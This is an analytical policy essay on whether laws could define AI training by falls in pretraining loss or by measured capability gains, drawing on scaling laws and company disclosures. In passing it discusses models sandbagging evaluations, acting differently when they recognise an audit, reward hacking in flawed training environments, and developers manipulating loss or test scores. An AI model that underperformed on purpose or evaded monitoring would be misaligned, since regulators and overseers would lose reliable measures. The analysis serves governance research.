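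For a language model, loss usually means cross-entropy. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, the software gives the model the preceding text and looks up the probability the model assigned to that token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 1/8, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.39 nats. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. The perplexity here is exactly 4, which means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

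Small differences in loss can matter. A fall of 0.07 nats means the model gives the correct token about 7% more probability on average.

### Two ways to measure a fall

The simplest rule would compare two checkpoints, one from before the process and one from after it:

net fall = L(start) − L(end)

where L is the loss on the reference data. The alternative is a running total, which adds up every fall along the way and ignores every rise:

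running total = Σ max(0, Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ)

Measuring the net fall in loss and adding up every fall give the same result if the loss only ever goes down. The results differ when a model forgets something and learns it again. For example, a model might start with a loss of 2.00 on general text, which rises to 2.30 after its developer trains it heavily on chemistry papers. The developer then mixes general text back in, and the loss falls to 1.98. The net fall is 0.02, but the running total is 0.32. If the loss instead rose to 2.30 and returned to 2.00 five times, the net fall would be zero and the running total 1.5.

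The net fall in loss doesn't capture the chemistry, which may be what a treaty is meant to address. The running total is large for the developer, but it would be just as large for someone who had merely damaged a model and repaired it. Engineers do this routinely when they round a model's weights to save memory and then train it briefly to recover the lost accuracy.

The running total also depends on how often someone measures the loss. If the loss moves up or down by 0.001 nats at random on each of 200,000 steps, about half of the steps lower it, and the total comes to about 100 nats for a model that has learned nothing. If someone measured only at the start and end, the total would equal the net fall, or zero if the loss had risen. A drafter could avoid this by counting only falls below the lowest loss the model has reached so far, but that total would be close to the net fall and would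 still miss the chemistry.

Another weakness of the net fall is that it depends on the starting point. If the measurement restarts with each run, a company can divide one long run into ten, each of which lowers the loss by a tenth of the total. If the starting point is always a network with random weights, the loss of every finished language model has already fallen by several nats, and the next small improvement hardly changes the total.

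### Most of the fall happens early

How badly the numbers fit a legal threshold is clear from an old formula. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted an equation to their losses. It became known as the Chinchilla formula, after a model with 70 billion weights that they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 / D⁰·²⁸

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the uncertainty that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and finite data. The constants describe DeepMind's data and methods at the time and do not fit today's models, but the formula's general shape is still useful for showing that gains shrink with each increase in size.

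A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives each token about the same probability, so its loss starts near ln(32,000), or 10.4. The table starts at that loss and then applies the formula, increasing the number of weights and the number of training tokens by the same factor each time compute grows tenfold.

| Model and data | Total FLOP | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
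| Random weights | 0 | 10.37 | |
| 70 billion weights, 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 2.42 | 7.95 |
| 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 0.49 |
| 221 billion weights, 4.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 | 0.07 |
| 700 billion weights, 14 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 0.05 |

Training on the first 10 billion tokens takes about 70 minutes on 1,000 H100s at full speed and lowers the loss by about 8 nats. This uses less compute than the level at which the MIRI draft begins to monitor training. A tenfold increase over Chinchilla's compute would take a developer well past the draft's ban, but it lowers the loss by only 0.07 nats. By the formula, a student who trains a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens lowers the loss by 7.8 nats, more than 100 times as much as that tenfold increase does. The student's training run takes less than two days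 on one H100 at full speed.

No threshold on the size of the fall can work with these numbers, because one low enough to cover the larger model would also cover nearly every student project. A drafter could instead measure the percentage fall in the part of the loss above the 1.69 floor, which is about 29% for each tenfold increase. But nobody knows the floor exactly, and it differs between kinds of text. If it were 1.74, the figure for the first tenfold increase would be 37% instead of 29%.

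The more workable option is to limit how low the loss can go, rather than how far it falls. A limit of 1.90 would allow Chinchilla and forbid the next model up. OpenAI proposed this kind of limit.

### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki argued on 22 November 2026 that perplexity could be a common metric for comparing developers and informing safety standards. The reasoning is that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress in compressing text, which is equivalent to predicting it. Perplexity would therefore track general intelligence regardless of how much of the development work AI systems did.

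Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the perplexity is about 2, but doesn't know what they will be.

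*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the short proposal, under which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Pachocki did not give a number for the first limit.

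Any limit near that range would apply soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. In November, OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. A successor would reach 0.70 in two and a half months at the faster rate, or in about a year and a half at the slower one.

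The case for loss is strongest against the operation counts that most laws use. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Jared Kaplan disclosed in a reply for Anthropic that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Algorithms had improved so much that pretraining loss now reflects a model's abilities far better than total training compute does. A developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without one run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, in which case California's threshold could miss the strongest models in the world. A limit on loss would apply to a better-trained model however little compute it took. Models also can't reach a maximum score on loss, as they can on ordinary tests, and a developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

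### What loss leaves out

Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The most important for a legal definition is that gains from reinforcement learning don't appear in the loss. The table gives both companies' figures, as 机器之心 reports them. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

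| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
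| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, so the slopes of their loss curves can be compared but the losses themselves cannot. The capability scores are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

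A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The three Sonnet models gained more than 10 points with no measurable change in loss. Even among the 2026 models, where loss and score generally improve together, Opus 5.5 scored higher than the August internal model despite a higher loss.

These are losses for the base model, before reinforcement learning. Measuring the finished model instead would not solve the problem, and might make it worse. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to produce useful answers, which can make it worse at predicting arbitrary text. The model's loss on the reference data could then rise, and under a net-fall rule the run would count as the opposite of training. Letting the finished model reason at length would not help either, since OpenAI says that reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

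A law that counted only improvements on a company's best earlier loss would have counted almost none of OpenAI's training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little over that period of almost three years and concludes that nearly all its progress came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

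Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He predicted the scores of 19 open reasoning models, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights, on Epoch's index from each one's base model loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a fixed limit (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result applies to the leading closed models. It might not, especially since a cap would push developers to put more effort into improving models in other ways. Halving the pace may be enough for a pacing agreement, but leaving out half of the progress is a serious gap in a definition of training.

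Loss can also fall without a matching gain in capability. METR, the evaluation group that published Cotra and Denain's analysis, found no break in capability indices to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from three METR researchers: models differ in how well they use extra output tokens as well as in loss, so a company can raise its test scores for a while with little change in loss, then lower the loss without a matching jump in scores.

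gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane account of the sudden fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of research at once. This fits Anthropic's curve, which fell more steadily before 2026 and shows a weaker acceleration. Toby Ord raised the possibility that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Ord also pointed out that newer models train on more code, which would flatter them on a test made of code. Ivanov's results give some reassurance here, because they barely changed between code, web text and other material.

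### How a company could raise its loss

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can manipulate the measured loss. A company facing a limit on loss reduction would want its loss to look worse than it is, which is easy to arrange. Suppose the software reserves 10% of the probability at every step for a token that it never prints. Every other token's probability is multiplied by 0.9, so the loss rises by −ln(0.9), or 0.105 nats. In the Chinchilla example, that would hide more than the gain from ten times the compute. The software can remove the reserved token and rescale the other probabilities before it writes anything, so users would notice no difference.

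An inspector would probably find a trick this crude. Kaplan's examples are harder to object to, because a developer could choose any of them for ordinary engineering reasons. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which reduces the loss, but they can do this differently or later. They can add other objectives alongside next-token prediction, or use a diffusion model for text, which doesn't train on cross-entropy in the usual way. They can also leave the model's test data in a different format from its training data. None of these choices has to make the model worse after reinforcement learning.

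Kaplan adds that a worse pretraining loss does a company almost no harm, since neither customers nor staff use the raw model. To lower a finished model's capability score, however, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, also said that a company could easily raise its perplexity. Davidmanheim agreed that someone could trivially sabotage perplexity on a known dataset, but thought it was still harder to game than most alternatives.

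### Would a limit push developers towards riskier training?

The third drawback is that developers who were stopped from improving their base models could take smaller ones and apply much more reinforcement learning. They could also move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, after the official measurement. Kaplan thinks this shift toward reinforcement learning would be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (tasks with automatic grading). If one has a flaw, a model can learn to pursue a high score in ways nobody intended, and the problem gets worse as the developer optimizes harder.

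As evidence, Anthropic published misalignment scores from automated audits of four models that went through post-training together. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, where lower is better, so the models with stronger base models behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

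The comparison also doesn't test the substitution Kaplan fears. To test it, Anthropic would have to train a small base model with heavy reinforcement learning and a large one with light reinforcement learning until both were equally capable, then audit the two.

However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too, and considers it riskier to limit pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted. This argument concerns a limit on pretraining alone. A treaty that also limited reinforcement learning would avoid much of the problem, but it would need a measure other than loss for reinforcement learning.

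### Measuring loss on someone else's model

Measuring a model's loss is simple and takes little compute. It requires only forward passes, so testing a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 23 minutes on one H100 at full speed. If the losses on individual tokens varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats and were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.001 nats. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the real margin would be larger, but more text would reduce it.

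Getting the right model is harder. Inspectors need the probability that the model gave to every token in the reference data, which public services don't usually provide. They also need the base model, because the finished one has a different loss. A company could hand over an early checkpoint instead of the final one. To check for this, inspectors would need the saved checkpoints and repeated training steps described earlier, and they would then already have most of the records needed to apply the weight-change rule directly.

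They also have to decide who chooses the reference data. If the data is public, it will end up in training sets. A model that has memorised the text gets a low loss without being any more capable, so an honest developer could cross a limit by accident. A dishonest developer could stay under the limit by removing all similar text from its training data, or by training the model to do badly on the reference text alone. Keeping the data secret makes both problems less likely, but the model still has to be run on it, and neither side will want to give the other its weights or its data. The test would need a secure facility like the one for recomputation.

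Ivanov avoided contamination by using only text newer than the models' training data. Inspectors could do the same and collect new text for every test. This works well for a rule about the fall in loss, because inspectors can run the old and new checkpoints on the same text. It works less well for a fixed limit such as 0.70, because a new set of documents may be easier or harder to predict than the last. Inspectors would have to keep an agreed older model and use it to recalibrate the limit each time.

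Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8 nats per token, and another splits it into 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.5. Both have a total loss of 200 nats, or 0.2 per byte, so they predict the passage equally well even though the second has a much lower loss per token. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models seem closer to the limit than they are. Measuring loss per byte largely corrects this. The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for the change.

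Differences in training data have no such simple correction. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten sets of questions rather than by loss on one fixed dataset, because a fixed dataset favors models whose training data resembles it. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. If larger runs follow the same pattern, most progress in pretraining comes from changes in training data, which make a loss test on a fixed dataset unfair.

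Models that don't produce text are a further problem. An image generator may learn to predict the noise in a picture, and its loss is then a squared error that can't be converted into nats per byte of text. A system that designs proteins or plays a game may have no loss on text. A treaty based on loss would need separate reference data and a separate limit for each kind of model, and someone would have to decide which ones applied to a model of more than one kind.

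### A pacing limit and a legal definition

Many of these objections matter less for the limit Pachocki proposed, which developers would adopt together. A developer that wants to comply can measure its own base model on its own data, correct for a change of tokenizer, and stop early if the result is close. Supporters answered Davidmanheim's criticism by saying that the post wasn't a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was easy. That is a fair answer for a voluntary arrangement, but under a law, whether a developer had complied would depend on how the adjustments were made.

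A voluntary limit can also leave training undefined. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. This didn't require a legal test for training, because Anthropic knew which run it was postponing. A treaty, however, has to cover companies that would prefer a narrower definition and companies that have never published a loss curve.

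Another problem is that the limit restricts how good a base model may become without identifying which activity counts as training. If a treaty defined training by the level of loss, reinforcement learning on a model just above the limit would be unrestricted, while a company that merely ran a model below the limit would have to explain why it wasn't training. A drafter who wanted to use loss would still need the weight-change rule to identify training runs, and could then set the loss at which a run had to pause.

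Stein-Perlman objects that a limit on trained models would still let companies accumulate better training methods, which could all be applied at once when the limit rose or someone stole them. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the compute companies use. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

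## Can a measured gain in capability be the trigger?

A capability test would count a process as training if it raised a model's performance on agreed tasks by more than a set amount compared with a specified earlier model. Regulators worry about what models can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or speeding up AI research, and this test measures that more directly than tests based on gradients, optimizer state or loss. It would cover the reinforcement learning that a loss test misses and exclude a fine-tuning run that made a model more polite but no more capable.

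The trouble is that a gain in capability is hard to measure, and a measured gain may have nothing to do with training.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Most laws count training compute because it is easier to measure than capability. Heim and Koessler defend this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), treating a threshold as a first filter to identify models for closer scrutiny. They cite Sara Hooker, who questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds may quickly become obsolete.

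Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) accepted part of Hooker's point in another study called *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They found that the link between compute and capability had weakened, because later stages of training can add a lot of capability for little compute. In one experiment they cite, fine-tuning a model with 1.3 billion weights raised its score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute. But they still considered compute the best proxy available before a model is deployed, because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it without seeing company secrets.

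Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. This strengthened the case against relying on compute, since some of these models had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" doesn't rule out the largest Claude models having used more, so the disclosure doesn't show that the strongest models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

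Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who announced the figure, argued that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said relying on 10²⁶ FLOPs alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had supported that threshold as a starting point in California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. It expects the change to affect its own models more than most, because it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

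Erben and colleagues had recommended the opposite change for the EU, raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. They wanted a regulator with limited staff to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and thought the existing threshold would cover too many older ones. The disagreement is partly about whether a threshold should track a fixed level of capability or the few largest training runs. Tracking a fixed level of capability means lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If the aim is to cover only the largest runs, the threshold has to rise as companies buy more chips. Neither the EU nor California has changed its threshold so far.

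Lowering a threshold also only helps for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today with 10²⁴, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about two and a half years. backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for international agreements because better algorithms may soon let people train dangerous models on computer clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

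### Capability tests that already exist

The EU's AI Act already has a capability test in principle. A model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which Recital 111 defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it designates other models as equivalent. Several items, such as parameter count, dataset size and training compute, describe what went into the model rather than what it can do.

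Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out how a regulator could measure high-impact capabilities. Their example uses four public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions: MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA-diamond has hard science questions, MATH-level-5 has competition mathematics, and HumanEval has programming tasks. They took the results of more than 30 models and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the combination of scores that best captures how the models differ. With each result written as a fraction, this gives

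score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The paper uses GPT-4o's score of 0.99 as an illustrative threshold. A model that got 70%, 45%, 60% and 90% on the four benchmarks would score 1.20 and count as having high-impact capabilities.

This formula tests a model's level of capability, not how much it has gained. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also update the threshold every six months to keep up with the most advanced models. That suits a law covering the most advanced models at any given time, but a treaty meant to stop AI capabilities from advancing would need a fixed reference model.

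According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers' own safety frameworks specify in advance which particular capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. To test for this, a developer might ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success rates. Such a trial resembles the feared harm much more closely than exam questions do, but it is slower and needs many more people.

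METR's time horizon is easier to picture. It is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. A law could then forbid doubling the time horizon of the best existing model.

### How an index merges many benchmarks

Any single benchmark is useful only for a limited range of models. Weak models get almost nothing right and strong ones get almost everything right, so neither group shows much difference. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale, and Epoch AI uses their approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that a model with capability C gets a score on a benchmark of

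σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Software searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all 1,324 known results. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks.

On the paper's scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 39% for GPT-4o and 79% for GPT-5. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and the same slope, it predicts 97% and 99.5%. The same gap in capability therefore produces a difference of about 40 points on the harder benchmark and about 2.5 points on the easier one.

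The index has no natural zero or unit. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the published scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only comparisons between models are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, so the conversion works fairly well on average but can be wrong for a particular model.

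A model's score can also change after it is first calculated, which is more awkward for a legal test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Epoch AI updates the index's underlying results as new data arrives, and re-estimates the models and benchmarks together each time. A model could therefore cross a legal threshold because someone else's model was given a new test. A treaty would have to freeze one version of the index, including its data.

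The choice of benchmarks matters too. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from AI agents, fitted a similar scale to individual tasks and compared it with Epoch's for 74 models, finding a rank correlation of 0.84. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the two scales would rank roughly one in six pairs of models in opposite orders. That is good agreement for research, but a company over the limit on one scale could reasonably ask for the other to be used.

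### What a rule about gains would have to fix

The baseline is the most important choice. Suppose a treaty defined training as any process that produced a model scoring more than 5 points above its developer's previous one. On Anthropic's internal index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 scored 4.8 points higher than Fable 5.1. Neither step would have counted, though the total gain was 9.5 points.

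A fixed baseline prevents this, but someone has to choose it. If the baseline is a model with random weights, every student project would show an enormous gain, as with loss. If it is the best model in the world when the treaty takes effect, student projects would not trigger the rule, but a company could use 10²⁶ FLOP to build an equal of that model from scratch and show no gain. That might be acceptable if the treaty's purpose is only to control new capabilities, but not if it is to control how many companies have dangerous models.

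The rule also has to say which tasks count and how to combine them. An average can hide a large gain in one area behind losses in others. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest measuring a model's level in several cognitive domains before and after a change, then adding up the differences:

d = Σ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|

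where Cₒ,ᵢ is the original model's level in domain i and Cₐ,ᵢ is the altered model's. If a model rises from 3 to 5 in one domain and falls from 3 to 1 in another, its average stays the same but d is 4. They favour this sum partly because successive changes in the same direction add up, so a developer gains nothing by splitting one improvement into several. A rule about gains would have to leave out the falls, giving 2 in this example. Otherwise, removing dangerous knowledge from a model could count as training it.

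A model's score can depend as much on its tools and effort as on its weights. In Ba and colleagues' experiments, allowing 32 attempts at each problem instead of one raised a model's score by 25 points. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore specify that models write out their reasoning, see no worked examples and take most tests three times, with the results averaged. For agent tasks, they suggest giving the model a command line, Python and a tool for editing files.

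They need only the relative differences between models, so they don't require the best possible set-up. *Messier* instead uses the software set-up that worked best for each model on each benchmark. A standard set-up is easier to repeat, but it understates the gain if the new model uses tools better than the old one did. Using the best set-up gives a result closer to what a determined user could achieve, but that result depends on how hard the testers looked for the set-up.

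Companies' own comparisons can't settle such questions, since Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's in different configurations. Outsiders would also struggle to check the scores. *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes on a Claude model's documentation, explains that Anthropic's index relies on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and that its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. A treaty would need independent testers with access to unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to something like this, and will admit outside testers, called embedded evaluators, with access similar to an employee's.

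### How large a gain has to be before a test can show it

Suppose a model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly, or 70%. A different 500 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different score by chance. For a true success rate p and n questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which here is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points. When inspectors compare two independent scores of this kind, the error in the difference is √2 times as large, or 2.90 points. By the usual statistical standard, the scores must differ by 1.96 times that, or 5.7 points, before chance is an unlikely explanation. If a model went from 70% to 75%, inspectors could not rule out that it hadn't improved at all.

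Inspectors can reduce the margin of error by giving both models the same questions, because an unusually easy or hard set then affects both. The margin then depends on how often only one of the two models is right. If that happens on 10% of 500 questions, the margin is about 1.96 × √(0.10 / 500), or 2.8 percentage points.

| Number of questions | Smallest clear difference, separate questions | Smallest clear difference, same questions |
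|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| 500 | 5.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 2,000 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Running the same test three times reduces the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't add any questions.

Repeated testing makes a false gain more likely. If inspectors test 20 checkpoints of a model that isn't improving, and each independent test has a 2.5% chance of showing a false gain, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Inspectors could require a larger difference on each test, but they would then miss more real gains.

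Trials with people are far less precise. If 15 of 50 novices succeed without a model and 25 of 50 succeed with it, the difference is 20 points and the margin of error is about 19. A developer could therefore run a fairly large trial of whether a model helps novices with biological weapons and barely detect an increase in the success rate from 30% to 50%.

### Scores that mislead

A developer that wants a low score is a bigger concern than chance. In the earlier example of Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula, the model that scored 1.20 would fall below GPT-4o's 0.99 if its result on GPQA-diamond dropped from 45% to 38%. That benchmark has 198 questions, so 14 deliberately wrong answers would be enough. Their tiered version, which saves money by exempting any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, is even easier to evade, because a company could avoid all the later tests by doing badly on that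 first one.

They propose several defences. Developers would be barred from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and regulators would look for violations through statistical analysis and whistleblowers. If a regulator got substantially better results using the methods the developer said it had used, the regulator's results would count. This last rule protects against a false report, but less well against a developer that honestly declares a weak method.

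They also expect reputation to deter cheating, since customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor product. Kaplan makes a similar argument for capability measures over loss. This reasoning is persuasive for models on sale, but the most capable models, like Anthropic's internal one from November 2026, may have no outside customers. A company could let such a model do badly on the official test without any customer noticing, while its own staff used the model's full abilities.

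A model might also lower its own score if it can tell that it is being tested and has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Kaplan cautions that Fable 5.2 may have recognised its audit, and the same caution applies to capability tests. Kaplan's figures concern behaviour rather than ability, so they don't show how much a model would lower its score.

Measured gains can also be wrong without any bad intent. A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark when the top three models are within a percentage point of the maximum, and in 2025 they already thought this might be true of HumanEval. A perfect result on all four of their benchmarks gives a score of 4.90, and 95% on each gives 4.39, so the successor to a model at 95% could show a gain of at most 0.51, however much better it was. New benchmarks solve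 this only if someone can still run the baseline model on them, so a treaty would have to preserve that model's weights.

An index is less prone to saturation because it can include harder benchmarks. But Ho and colleagues warn that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because there are few good results to estimate it from. They also found that some models don't fit a single scale. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves locating images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. A company that specialised in an area the index barely covered could make a large advance with only a small rise in its score.

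Contamination, which also affects loss tests on public data, raises scores instead, because a model that has memorised the answers can score higher without becoming more capable. Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks so that developers can test their own models, but they suggest that regulators also keep hidden questions. Inspectors could also use new material for every test, as with loss. Writing new questions takes more work, but makes it harder for a company to train a model to fail particular ones.

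### Gains that involve no training

Even a perfect measurement of capability gain would not show that anyone had trained a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues list several ways to improve performance without modifying a model: better prompts, software that organises its work, access to tools, and generating many answers and choosing among them. A rule that counted every measured gain as training would cover all of these. In Saka's experiments, a model recalled new facts far better when they were in its prompt than after training on them, so a test based on measured gain would give more weight to writing the prompt than to the actual training.

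A supporter could reply that this is a merit. If the danger lies in what a system can do, it shouldn't matter whether the ability came from new weights or better tools. A capability test would cover the gains from longer reasoning that the weight-change rule leaves out. It would also handle the methods that caused problems for earlier tests, including saved fast weights and notes a model writes for itself.

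This reply works well for a rule about which systems people may operate, but much less well for a rule about training, because a treaty has to forbid something that a particular person does. If someone publishes software that makes an open model much better at programming, everyone who already had the model can do more with it, but it would be strange to say that they had all trained it. A score can even rise when nobody has changed the system, because a tester has found a better way to ask the questions. An inspector who allowed more attempts, as in Ba and colleagues' experiments, would record a large gain but have no one to hold responsible for it.

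A drafter could avoid this by keeping the prompts, tools and number of attempts the same when comparing the old weights with the new ones. Any real gain would then come from the weights. But the test would lose its coverage of improved tools, which its supporters counted as a merit, and would in effect be the weight-change rule with a minimum size of improvement. That minimum could still be useful, because it would exempt CASAL, the method for reducing made-up facts, if the capability gain was small, while still covering reinforcement learning that made a model much stronger. However, the result would be known only after the change, so a developer might not know in advance whether it needed permission.

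Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also want to limit the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities, but they reject measured effects as the test because they consider it infeasible to judge whether each activity improves capabilities. They instead sort activities by type, and would rather count a harmless activity than miss one that speeds up progress. An attempt to make a model more capable can therefore count even if it fails.

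## Which tests can be applied before a run begins?

Before a training run starts, a developer knows how it will train the model and roughly how much compute it will use, but not how good the model will be. It can often forecast the final loss closely, but capability much less accurately. Tests based on loss or capability give a result only after at least part of the run has taken place. A treaty can still use them if it requires developers to declare forecasts and stop for checks during the run.

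### Why timing matters

Legal theorists distinguish rules, whose content is settled before people act, from standards, whose content is settled afterwards (Kaplow 1992, *Rules Versus Standards*). For water pollution, a rule might list banned substances, while a standard might forbid releasing anything hazardous and leave a court to decide later what that includes (Kaplow 1997, *General Characteristics of Rules*). Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out how it applies to their plans.

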